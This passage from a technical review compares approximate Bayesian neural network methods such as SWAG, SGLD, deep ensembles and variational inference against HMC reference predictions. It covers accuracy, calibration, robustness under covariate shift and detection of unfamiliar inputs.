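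The bounds assume independent samples, which can be drawn directly from SWAG's Gaussian. With a stored set of networks, the user can pick one at random each time, with replacement, and the bounds then apply to the average of the stored set. Using a chain's samples in their original order would violate the assumption, because the first few dozen might all come from one part of the posterior.

For a small set built from several starts, a rougher check is to average the predictions within each start, take the variance V of those M averages, and use √(V/M) as the standard error of the overall prediction. This includes both terms of the variance formula, since the expected value of V is B + W/n. Treating all Mn networks as independent would make the standard error too small whenever the starts differ. With B = 0.04, W = 0.02 and two starts of five draws each, the true standard error is 0.15, but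 assuming independence would typically give about 0.06.

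## How the methods compare with the reference on ordinary test data

A single normally trained network picks a different class from the long-run reference on about one CIFAR-10 test image in seven. Izmailov and colleagues measured this disagreement for several methods on the 10,000 test images. The first row of the table compares one HMC chain with the average of the other two, which suggests how close another method could reasonably come.

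| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Images with a different class | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain | 89.64% | 94.01% | 599 | 0.074 |
| Cyclical stochastic-gradient HMC | 89.63% | 92.67% | 733 | 0.099 |
| SGLD | 89.32% | 91.54% | 846 | 0.110 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49% | 91.52% | 848 | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45% | 88.75% | 1,125 | 0.136 |
| One trained network | 83.44% | 85.48% | 1,452 | 0.190 |

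Mean-field variational inference fits a Gaussian that treats the weights as independent. It was further from HMC than the deep ensemble was, even though people often describe the ensemble as less Bayesian.

Accuracy is a poor guide to a method's distance from the reference. The cyclical sampler classified only one fewer image correctly than the HMC chain, yet it chose a different class from the reference on 733 images. Seligmann and colleagues measured 90.3% accuracy for the full average of the released HMC samples, 1.8 percentage points higher than the deep ensemble here. The ensemble disagreed with the reference on 8.5% of the images, so its lower accuracy accounts for only a small part of the disagreement.

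SGLD and the deep ensemble are practically tied. Their agreement with HMC differs by two images, and their total variation by 0.005. According to the paper's discussion, ensembles beat SGLD on total variation, but SGLD is slightly ahead in the table. In the published abstract, Izmailov and colleagues call the two "similarly close to HMC", which fits the numbers better.

To reach this distance, SGLD took 10,000 epochs of training to produce 900 networks, and the ensemble took 25,000 to produce 50. SGLD therefore needed less than half the training but 18 times as many forward passes per prediction.

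The team tuned the methods for accuracy, so the table shows how closely they match the reference in ordinary use. A user who tuned them against the reference predictions could probably get a closer match.

### How precise the reference is

The HMC row also gives a rough estimate of the error in the reference itself. Suppose each chain's average prediction deviates independently from the average over unlimited chains, with a squared deviation of one unit, and that the squares of independent deviations add. The squared distance between one chain and the average of the other two is then 1 + 1/2 units, and the squared distance between the average of all three and the unlimited average is 1/3 of a unit. The reference is therefore √(0.333/1.5) × 0.074, or about 0.035, from the unlimited average.

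In the worst case, an error of 0.035 in the reference could change the gap between two methods' distances by twice that, 0.07. Allowing for this, the table shows only that the single trained network is further from the reference than the ensemble, SGLD and the cyclical sampler are. But the worst case requires the reference's errors to line up with the differences between two methods on most images. Errors unrelated to the methods would add 0.003 to 0.006 to each distance and leave the order unchanged.

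The estimate assumes that the three chains do not share an error. If they all missed the same part of the posterior, the reference would be less precise than estimated.

The distances also depend on how each method was set up. Seligmann and colleagues' deep ensemble was 0.144 from HMC, further than this one, partly because it generally had five members instead of 50. But it was also almost six percentage points more accurate, so the training must have differed too.

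### Confidence and calibration

The entropies described earlier show that the ensemble's predictions are more confident than HMC's, while SGLD's are slightly less confident than HMC's. The size of SGLD's error depends on the step size. In an earlier draft of the study, Izmailov and colleagues found that SGLD was clearly underconfident relative to HMC at a step size of 3 × 10⁻⁶ but matched it well at 10⁻⁶. This fits the one-dimensional example in the SGLD section.

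A deep ensemble has no equivalent setting. Adding members makes its averaged predictions less confident, but only up to a limit that depends on how much separately trained networks disagree.

The ensemble can be more confident than HMC and still be well calibrated. In the draft, HMC, SGLD and the ensemble were all correct more often than their confidence implied. Suppose HMC has a mean confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 90%, while an ensemble has a mean confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 88.5%. The ensemble is then better calibrated overall because its higher confidence is closer to its accuracy. Temperature scaling would sharpen its predictions, which would improve its calibration but move its confidence further from HMC's.

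For the draft's figures, the ensemble and SGLD trained on all 50,000 images, whereas HMC used 40,960. More data generally makes a posterior narrower, so some of the ensemble's extra confidence may come from the extra images.

The draft also warns against drawing conclusions about true Bayesian networks from SGLD's performance. The table supports this warning, since SGLD's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the HMC chain's, but its total variation from the reference was about 50% larger than the chain's.

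### Regression benchmarks

SWAG is missing from the CIFAR-10 table, but Izmailov and colleagues included it in the comparison on five small regression data sets described earlier. They split each data set 20 times into 90% training data and 10% test data. HMC had the lowest prediction error on every data set except Boston, which concerns house prices. SWAG and subspace inference, which samples only within a few directions of weight space, had slightly lower errors there but much worse log-likelihoods, so SWAG evidently predicted the mean well but got the uncertainty wrong.

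This comparison is weak evidence of how close SWAG is to HMC. The team took the SWAG results from an earlier paper instead of running SWAG alongside HMC, and they compared only test scores.

In *Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks*, Staber and Da Veiga (2022) directly compared the distributions from 13 approximations with an HMC reference on four artificial regression problems. The approximations included stochastic-gradient samplers, Gaussian approximations, dropout and deep ensembles, and the networks had between 2,651 and 20,501 weights. For the reference, they ran three HMC chains of 200 iterations, with 10,000 leapfrog steps each, and discarded the first half of every chain.

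They measured distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let u and u′ be two independent draws from a method, and v and v′ two independent draws from HMC. With the version they chose, the squared distance is

MMD² = 2E‖u − v‖ − E‖u − u′‖ − E‖v − v′‖

Each vector can hold either a network's weights or its predictions on all the test inputs. The distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical. When the vectors hold predictions, the distance also reflects how predictions for different inputs vary together, which agreement and total variation do not measure.

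Like the other measures, MMD requires care with small samples. If we compute it from S exact posterior samples and include each sample's zero distance from itself, its expected square is E‖v − v′‖/S.

Staber and Da Veiga also measured coverage, the share of new observations that fall inside a method's 95% intervals. They generated 500 training sets for each problem so that the measurement would include variation between training sets. They found that careful tuning could give both accurate predictions and the intended coverage. This doesn't prove that a method is close to HMC, because even exact Bayesian intervals may not contain 95% of new observations if the prior or the likelihood is wrong.

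On the problem with test inputs within the training range, SGLD and stochastic-gradient HMC performed similarly. Control variates made both samplers much worse at large step sizes, probably because the chains moved far from the trained solution. Replacing that solution with the chain's current position at regular intervals seemed to fix this for SGLD but not for stochastic-gradient HMC. Preconditioned SGLD reached the intended coverage easily but predicted the mean less accurately.

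They also tested the kernelised Stein discrepancy, which compares samples with the gradient of the log posterior and doesn't require an HMC run. They concluded that it isn't reliable enough to use alone. Samples that cover only one basin can score well on it, just as they can pass the temperature checks for SGLD.

### The 2021 competition

Competitors in the 2021 competition aimed at the HMC predictions themselves, so their entries are better evidence of how close a method can get. According to *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), the organisers provided stochastic-gradient samplers, variational methods and deep ensembles as baselines and received hundreds of submissions. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) lists the scores of the top three entries:

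| Entry | CIFAR-10 agreement | CIFAR-10 total variation | Medical images, agreement | Medical images, total variation | Regression, Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Multi-IVON | 78.7% | 0.198 | 88.4% | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| 2. SWAG with SGLD | 77.8% | 0.219 | 89.0% | 0.098 | 0.166 |
| 3. Sequential anchored ensemble | 77.3% | 0.210 | 87.5% | 0.107 | 0.116 |

Multi-IVON fits a Gaussian during each of several training runs and combines the results. A sequential anchored ensemble trains its members one after another and pulls each towards a different random draw from the prior.

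The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one predicted distribution into another. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the usual version is √((μ₁ − μ₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²). The distance can be large because the mean, the width, or both are wrong.

No entry came first on every dataset. The SWAG and SGLD entry was slightly the closest of the three to HMC on medical images but the furthest on regression. On CIFAR-10, it chose HMC's class more often than the third-placed entry did (higher agreement), but its probabilities were further from HMC's (higher total variation).

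The competition winners' CIFAR-10 distances are about twice those for cyclical stochastic-gradient HMC in the 2021 study. This doesn't mean that the winners did worse than an off-the-shelf sampler, because the competition used a different, older network, AlexNet, and its HMC reference therefore describes a different posterior.

A version of Multi-IVON was also among the methods closest to HMC in Seligmann and colleagues' comparison. The second-placed entry combined SWAG with SGLD, so its score doesn't show how much each contributed.

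### A 2026 comparison on small networks

In *SCOPE Before You Sample*, Moslemi, Liang and Shahbaba (2026) compared HMC with SGLD, a deep ensemble and a Gaussian similar to SWAG, all with the same network design and prior. They tested small regression networks, with at most 4,933 weights, on two simulations and six main real data sets, and repeated everything 20 times. Their HMC chain started from a trained network and ran for 45,000 iterations of 20 leapfrog steps each.

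They also tested their own method, SCOPE, which runs a sampler only in the weight directions that most affect the edges of its prediction intervals and draws the rest from a Gaussian. The table shows how much worse each method's log loss was than HMC's. The column for typical size is calculated from the published scores and ignores whether a method did better or worse than HMC.

| Method | Networks averaged | Median difference | Typical size of difference | Worst difference | Median seconds |
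|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,171 |
| SCOPE | 4,000 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 89 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 1.29 | 1,634 |
| SWAG-style Gaussian | 2,000 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 91 |
| SGLD | 2,000 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.83 | 105 |

SCOPE's median difference of 0.002 makes it look closer to HMC than it is. It beat HMC by 0.21 on one data set and lost by 0.27 on another, and positive and negative differences offset each other in a signed median. Ignoring sign, its typical difference is about 0.05. The ensemble's median also understates its difference from HMC, because the ensemble beat HMC on two data sets.

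The deep ensemble also took longer than HMC, with each of its five members trained for 7,000 epochs. On a network this small, anyone with enough compute for a deep ensemble also has enough to run HMC.

SGLD's poor results look like a failed run, so they are better evidence about the settings used than about SGLD in general. On five of the 11 problems (counting three additional data sets), its log loss was within 0.005 of a single trained network's, as it would be if the 2,000 networks being averaged were nearly identical. On four others it was much worse, possibly because the team used batches of only eight examples and the minibatch noise pushed the chain too far from the solution.

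The Gaussian isn't standard SWAG either, as Moslemi and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted it to 60 snapshots from 600 steps of Adam, a common training algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight. Snapshots from such a short run may not spread far enough to represent even the region around one solution.

The HMC reference also has limits. On a data set about superconductors, its 2,000 samples were equivalent to about 257 independent draws for a typical test point and 30 for the slowest-mixing one. Rerunning HMC on four data sets with three chains and different settings changed the log loss by at most 0.023, so smaller differences from HMC, such as the ensemble's 0.01 or less on two data sets, mean little.

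The ensemble also fell furthest behind HMC on the superconductor data, by 1.29. This dataset has 81 input variables and only 1,000 training examples. Most of the gap seems to come from overconfidence. Moslemi and colleagues built 90% prediction regions for each method and sized them on held-out data so that each method covered about 90% of new observations. After this correction, the ensemble's regions on the superconductor data were only 9% larger than HMC's, while the SWAG-style Gaussian's were 25% larger.

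In the two simulations, the team knew the true distribution of the data and measured each method's total variation from it.

| Method | Simulation 1 | Simulation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.066 | 0.213 |
| SCOPE | 0.070 | 0.209 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.065 | 0.276 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.145 | 0.236 |
| SGLD | 0.162 | 0.321 |
| SWAG-style Gaussian | 0.166 | 0.354 |

These distances are measured from the truth, but they also limit how far each method can be from HMC. In the first simulation, the ensemble's total variation from the truth is 0.145 and HMC's is 0.066, so the total variation between the two must lie between 0.079 and 0.211. The same calculation gives 0.096 to 0.228 for SGLD and 0.100 to 0.232 for the Gaussian. The ranges overlap almost completely, so we can't use the table to rank the three by closeness to HMC, even though the ensemble was the closest of the three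 to the truth in both simulations.

### Rankings at equal numbers of networks

Most of these comparisons use different numbers of networks for different methods, but some of the rankings still hold at equal numbers. Discarding some of a method's networks at random does not, in expectation, bring the average of the rest closer to the reference. So a method that is closer than another despite using fewer networks should still be closer when we thin the other to the same number.

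Of the two stochastic-gradient samplers, the cyclical sampler was closer to HMC on CIFAR-10. Its total variation from HMC was 0.099 with 180 networks, while SGLD's was 0.110 with 900. The cyclical sampler should still be closer when both use 180 networks.

The cyclical sampler was also closer to the reference than the deep ensemble, but it used 180 networks against the ensemble's 50. Thinning it to 50 independent networks would add about 0.64σ²(1/50 − 1/180) to its squared distance, where σ is the typical standard deviation of a predicted probability across networks. Its distance would reach the ensemble's 0.115 only if σ were about 0.6. The largest possible value on a two-class image is 0.5, and the networks' predictions are similar on many CIFAR-10 images, so the cyclical sampler would very probably still be closer with 50 networks.

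SGLD's small lead over the ensemble is less certain. By the same calculation, it would disappear with 50 networks each if σ were about 0.3. That value is high for a test set with many easy images, but the lead is also smaller than the likely error in the reference.

With five networks each, even the cyclical sampler's lead over the ensemble is uncertain. If σ is 0.15 for both, the expected distances are about 0.112 for the sampler and 0.126 for the ensemble. If σ is instead 0.20 for the sampler and 0.10 for the ensemble, the order reverses, with distances of about 0.122 and 0.120. The second case is plausible because a sampler is meant to visit networks that fit the data less closely than trained ones do.

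The CIFAR-10 table also doesn't show which method is best for someone who can run only one network. The ordinarily trained network was furthest from the reference, at a distance of 0.190, but every other method averaged at least dozens of networks. A single SGLD or HMC sample could easily be further away.

Moslemi and colleagues used 2,000 networks each for SGLD and their SWAG-style Gaussian. The Gaussian had the better log loss on nine of the 11 problems. This result ranks two particular implementations by test score, and few people would run 2,000 networks for each prediction.

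It remains unclear how standard SWAG ranks, because Seligmann and colleagues compared 50 SWAG draws with ensembles of about five networks. None of the comparisons in this section includes SWA. A few SWA and SWAG runs would fill both gaps if they used the same network and prior as the released HMC samples and were scored at 1, 5, 10 and 50 networks with the equal-sample control described earlier.

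## Where predictions diverge on shifted and unfamiliar inputs

All the approximations move further from the long-run reference when test images differ from the training images. Izmailov and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 test set with noise, blur, fog and similar corruptions added. They trained networks with each method on clean images, tested them on 16 corruptions at five intensities, and averaged the results.

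| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Total variation | Total variation on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain | 70.91% | 86.00% | 0.133 | 0.074 |
| Cyclical stochastic-gradient HMC | 76.43% | 80.93% | 0.194 | 0.099 |
| The same with preconditioning | 73.42% | 79.65% | 0.205 | 0.111 |
| Stochastic-gradient HMC | 78.20% | 78.98% | 0.203 | 0.109 |
| SGLD | 78.80% | 77.99% | 0.214 | 0.110 |
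| Deep ensemble of 50 | 76.99% | 79.29% | 0.220 | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 75.40% | 75.47% | 0.245 | 0.136 |
| One trained network | 71.04% | 72.01% | 0.334 | 0.190 |

On corrupted images, the total variation distance from the HMC reference is nearly double that on clean images for every method. SGLD and the deep ensemble each chose a different class from HMC on about one in twelve clean images and more than one in five corrupted images.

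The reference is also less precise. The first row again compares one HMC chain with the average of the other two, and their agreement falls from 94.01% to 86.00%. The calculation in the previous section puts the reference about 0.063 from the average over unlimited chains, compared with 0.035 on clean images. SGLD and the ensemble differ by only 0.006, and the two measures rank them in opposite orders, so we can't tell from the table which is closer to the true model average.

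### Why a closer match can mean lower accuracy

On corrupted images, HMC is less accurate than most of the methods that approximate it. One HMC chain classified 70.91% of the images correctly, compared with 78.80% for SGLD and 76.99% for the ensemble. Even the average of all 720 HMC samples, combined across chains, did worse than a single trained network on most corruptions. At the highest level of pixelation, HMC was 44% accurate and the trained network 69%, although HMC was more than five percentage points better on clean images.

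Someone choosing between the stochastic-gradient samplers would therefore pick the cyclical one to match the reference and plain SGLD to classify damaged photographs.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) later looked for the cause in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, which studies changes in the inputs that leave the relation between inputs and labels the same. They ran HMC on small networks and found the same weakness. Under one prior, HMC on a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, did no better than guessing on brightened or foggy digits, while a deep ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90% accuracy. When they tested the MNIST networks on photographs of house numbers, HMC was nearly 20 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training.

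The team's explanation for this concerns the exact posterior, so it would apply even to a perfect sampler. It therefore doesn't depend on whether the 2021 HMC chains converged, which is in doubt.

### Weights that the training data never constrain

The pixels near the border of an MNIST image are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. Let w be a weight in the first layer that multiplies one of these pixels. The product is always zero, so the likelihood doesn't depend on w. If the prior treats w as independent of the other weights, then

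p(w, other weights | D) = p(w) p(other weights | D)

The posterior for w is therefore identical to its prior. Each posterior sample contains a random value of w, which affects predictions only when a test image has a bright pixel in that position. In ordinary training with weight decay, however, only the penalty acts on w, and it pulls w to zero.

This can also happen with pixels that aren't black. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness in the training data, the likelihood depends only on the sum of their weights, so the difference between the weights keeps its prior spread. In general, any weighted sum of inputs that is constant across the training set leaves one combination of weights and bias unconstrained by the data. Convolutional networks apply the same small filter all over the image, so for them the weighted sum must have the same value in every filter-sized patch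 of the training images.

Izmailov and colleagues tested this explanation on MNIST. They found the directions in which the training images vary most and least, and projected the first-layer weights onto them. In the directions with least variation, the HMC weights were spread almost exactly as under the prior, while the weights from ordinary training were close to zero. They then added noise to the test images along the 50 most variable directions or the 50 least variable. HMC and ordinary training performed about equally well under the first kind of noise, but the second kind degraded only HMC's performance.

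The same thing can happen without any shift if there is very little training data, because many combinations of inputs will be constant by chance. With 50 training digits, HMC was 53.4% accurate and ordinary training 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, they were practically equal.

### An example with one weight

Suppose a two-class classifier's score for the correct class is 2 + wx, where x is 0 in all the training data. On clean inputs, it gives the correct class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 0.88. With the CIFAR-10 prior variance of 1/5, w has a posterior standard deviation of 0.447.

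If a corruption raises x to 10, the term wx has a standard deviation of 4.47. Raising a hundred border pixels to 1, each with its own independent weight, would have the same effect. A posterior sample picks the wrong class when wx is below −2, which happens 33% of the time. The true model average therefore gives the correct class a probability of only 0.66, while a network with w = 0 still gives it 0.88.

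In this example, the full average gives a less confident prediction but still predicts the correct class, because positive and negative values of w are equally likely. An average of five samples predicts the wrong class about 18% of the time.

With a hidden layer, even the full average can pick the wrong class. Suppose wx feeds into a ReLU unit that outputs 1 on clean inputs. Negative values of wx can lower the output only to 0, but positive values can raise it without limit, so the unit's average output rises from 1 to 2.3. More samples don't remove this shift, and if the unit raises the score of a wrong class, the averaged prediction moves towards that class.

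In practice, both effects seem to occur. Izmailov and colleagues measured the accuracy of a fully connected network on MNIST with different numbers of HMC samples:

| Test images | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| Motion blur | 81.6% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Impulse noise | 85.3% | 90.7% | 91.3% |
| Stripe | 28.2% | 34.8% | 38.0% |
| Brightness | 23.7% | 22.3% | 23.4% |

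Ten samples are as accurate as 1,200 on clean digits, but six percentage points less accurate on digits with impulse noise and ten points less accurate on digits with stripes. Someone who chooses the number of samples using clean validation data may therefore keep too few for shifted inputs. Extra samples don't help on brightened digits, as we would expect if the error comes from a shift that averaging doesn't cancel.

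### What the example predicts for SWA, SWAG and SGLD

The next table applies the example to the methods in this comparison. Its values are inferred from the update rules, not measured. The SGLD rows assume that w starts at 0 and that the step size and batch size match those in the 2021 HMC study.

| Method | Standard deviation of w | Single networks that pick the wrong class | Average probability of the correct class |
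|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training or SWA | 0 | 0% | 0.88 |
| SWAG | Close to 0 | 0% | 0.88 |
| SGLD after 100 epochs | 0.21 | 17% | 0.77 |
| SGLD after 1,000 epochs | 0.43 | 32% | 0.67 |
| Exact posterior | 0.447 | 33% | 0.66 |

In SWA, as in ordinary training, only weight decay acts on w, so its average over late snapshots is close to zero. Training also usually starts from small weights, so w would usually be small even without weight decay. In the covariate-shift study, networks trained without weight decay were still fairly robust, though generally less so when their starting weights were larger.

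SWAG's Gaussian has almost no width in such directions, so SWAG should be robust to this kind of corruption too, although the same narrowness makes it a poor approximation of the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues make the robustness argument for SWAG but do not test it.

SGLD adds noise to every weight, including those the data don't constrain. A short chain started from a trained network would still be fairly robust, because the unconstrained weights would not have had time to spread. After a burn-in of 1,000 epochs, though, they should have nearly their full prior spread, and SGLD should be almost as fragile as HMC.

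The CIFAR-10-C results contradict this last prediction, since SGLD was the most accurate method in the table. One possible reason is that colour photographs have few combinations of pixels that are exactly constant, so the example may describe the important weights badly. Among the samplers, accuracy fell from 78.80% for SGLD to 78.20% with momentum, 76.43% with momentum and cycles, and 73.42% with all of these plus preconditioning. Momentum and preconditioning both help a chain move in flat directions, so this order would make sense if plain SGLD had not finished spreading in the directions that matter. Neither study reports the spread of the first-layer weights in the SGLD chains, which would be needed to confirm this.

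Izmailov and colleagues tested mean-field variational inference on MNIST. With Gaussian noise, it was 62.5% accurate, compared with 43.2% for HMC and 70.6% for ordinary training. On brightened digits, it was 68.9% accurate, compared with 22.3% for HMC and 50.6% for ordinary training. They explain that a Gaussian with independent weights can't represent the spread of a combination of several weights that the training data don't constrain. But it can represent the spread of a single weight on a black pixel, and MNIST has many black pixels, so this explanation doesn't fully account for the method's robustness to noise.

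### Changing the prior or the temperature

If the trouble comes from the prior spread of unconstrained weights, a narrower prior on those weights should help. The covariate-shift study proposes a prior called EmpCov for the first layer:

p(w) = N(0, aΣ + εI)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, a sets the overall scale, and ε is a small positive number. A pixel that never changes has zero variance in Σ, so its weight has a prior variance of only ε. With ε = 0.0001 in the earlier example, wx would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and practically every sample would pick the correct class.

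On a small convolutional network for MNIST, the EmpCov prior raised HMC's accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% on images with Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% on images with impulse noise. On CIFAR-10, the prior made HMC competitive with a deep ensemble, though HMC was still worse than a single trained network on images with altered contrast.

EmpCov did little to improve accuracy on brightened or foggy digits. These corruptions raise the average pixel value, and adding a constant c to every pixel changes a filter's output by c times the sum of its weights. A second prior, which favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero, greatly improved accuracy on both corruptions but not on Gaussian noise. Users would therefore need some idea of what kind of shift to expect. Heavier-tailed priors, such as the Laplace distribution, did not solve the problem.

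The released HMC samples can't serve as a reference for a network with an EmpCov prior, so measuring method error for that network would require another long HMC run.

Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, because it multiplies the variance of an unconstrained weight by T. At T = 0.01, the weight in the example has a standard deviation of 0.045, and the average probability of the correct class recovers to 0.87. Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC matched ordinary training on noisy MNIST digits at T = 0.001, which no change in the prior's overall scale had achieved.

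However, the later study found that cold posteriors mostly help with noise. On MNIST, they reduced accuracy on brightened and striped digits and barely changed the average over all corruptions. On CIFAR-10, they improved performance on some corruptions but significantly reduced it on clean images. Cooling is therefore only a partial remedy for corrupted inputs.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some inputs belong to none of the network's classes, such as a house number shown to a network trained to classify only animals and vehicles. The network should flag these inputs as unfamiliar, so the score should measure detection instead of accuracy. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

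The prior spread that lowers HMC's accuracy could help on unfamiliar inputs. In the one-weight example, the model average's confidence drops from 0.88 to 0.66 on the strange input, while a trained network's confidence stays the same.

HMC was only slightly better than a deep ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images. Izmailov and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and used the probability of the top class to detect images from other datasets. HMC scored 0.857 on CIFAR-100 images and 0.881 on house numbers, while the deep ensemble scored 0.853 on both. A specialised detector based on Mahalanobis distance scored 0.882 and 0.991, so someone who only needs to recognise unfamiliar images has better options than sampling weights.

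Low confidence is an imperfect signal because a familiar input can also be ambiguous. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, separate the two causes with entropy:

model uncertainty = (entropy of the averaged prediction) − (average entropy of each network's prediction)

If every network gives two classes 50% each, the two terms are equal and the model uncertainty is zero. If half the networks give one class 100% and the other half give the other class 100%, the first term is 0.69, the second is zero, and the model uncertainty is 0.69. The distinction is especially useful for language models because even familiar text often has several reasonable next words.

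The mutual information between the prediction and the weights is always zero for a single network, so SWA can't use it, and with S networks it can't exceed log S. A small set of networks underestimates both the mutual information and the entropy of the averaged prediction.

Duffield and colleagues used model uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs in the Llama 3 experiment mentioned earlier. For this experiment, Sommer and Rügamer list a detection score of 0.95 for stochastic-gradient HMC and 0.80 for SGD. But stochastic-gradient HMC had a worse loss on English text, at 4.40 compared with 4.20, so neither score can be inferred from the other. Because the listed baseline is plain SGD rather than a deep ensemble, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement in detection came from the sampler and how much from having several networks to compare.

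### Shifts between laboratories, patients and cities

Artificial corruptions may not resemble the changes in input that occur when a network is in use. In 2023, Seligmann and colleagues compared methods on more realistic shifts. According to a summary by Sørensen and colleagues, methods that cover several basins often generalised better and were better calibrated, although the gains depended on the task and the network.

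Sørensen and colleagues' own sleep-stage study, from October 2026, covers almost all the methods discussed here, but not HMC. They trained both networks on 169 day-long recordings from ordinary mice, divided into four-second windows, and tested them on five groups of recordings from narcoleptic mice, other laboratories or rats. The ensemble, MultiSWA and MultiSWAG each used ten training runs. The table gives the log loss averaged over the five groups, and the AUROC for recognising that a recording came from one of them.

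| Method | Log loss, U-Sleep | Log loss, CNN-GRU | Detection, U-Sleep | Detection, CNN-GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 0.481 | 0.423 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| SWA | 0.435 | 0.396 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| SWAG | 0.376 | 0.361 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| SGLD | 0.362 | 0.375 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.347 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| MultiSWA | 0.315 | 0.382 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.311 | 0.352 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

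With both networks, the deep ensemble had the best log loss on shifted recordings, but MultiSWA did better than the ensemble on ordinary test data. So for someone limited to ten forward passes, the choice between MultiSWA, which averages weights within each run, and the ensemble, which keeps the trained networks as they are, can depend on whether the inputs will shift. MultiSWAG was the safest choice overall, with the best average rank for log loss across the two networks and all the test sets.

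SWAG and SGLD performed similarly, and each did better with one of the networks. Results varied a lot between training runs. For U-Sleep, the 95% interval around SWA's log loss was ±0.105, wide enough to include the results for SWAG and SGLD. Temperature scaling of the single network recovered little of the improvement, lowering its log loss only to 0.460 and 0.396. These gains are therefore more convincing than those on ordinary test data, where temperature scaling alone can produce much of the improvement.

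The detection scores don't match the one-weight example. SWA, a single network, detected shifted recordings about as well as any other method, while SGLD barely improved on ordinary training with CNN-GRU. Sørensen and colleagues started SGLD from the trained network, so its unconstrained weights may not have spread far. SWA's score shows that predictions can become less certain on unfamiliar inputs without any spread in the weights.

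Detecting data from a new laboratory is also easier than finding windows that are ambiguous or have faulty signals. No method consistently outperformed the single network at finding windows that two human scorers had labelled differently. For windows with faulty signals, the single U-Sleep network scored 0.44, worse than guessing. SGLD raised this to 0.66, the best result for that network.

SWAG did less well at detecting unfamiliar inputs in three experiments from *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*. The first trained networks to predict deaths among adult intensive-care patients, then tested whether the networks could recognise newborns as unfamiliar. The second used film reviews and news articles, and the third used air-quality data from Beijing and Guangzhou.

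| Familiar and unfamiliar data | SWAG | Deep ensemble of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult and newborn patients | 0.634 | 0.738 |
| Film reviews and news | 0.613 | 0.657 |
| Beijing and Guangzhou | 0.585 | 0.730 |

SWAG averaged 512 draws on the patient data and 250 on the air-quality data, so too few samples can't explain why it did worse than five trained networks. Poor predictions for familiar patients can't explain it either, because SWAG separated adults who died from those who survived as well as an ordinary network did, with an AUROC of 0.922 for both.

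The choice of uncertainty score probably explains part of the contrast with the sleep study. Sørensen and colleagues used the entropy of the averaged prediction, which can rise even if all the networks agree, whereas these three experiments used the disagreement between networks. Draws from one SWAG Gaussian hardly differ in directions that the training data leave unconstrained, so they may give similar predictions on the inputs where they should differ. Someone who uses SWAG to flag unfamiliar inputs should therefore try the entropy of the averaged prediction as well as the disagreement, or fit Gaussians around several separate training runs.
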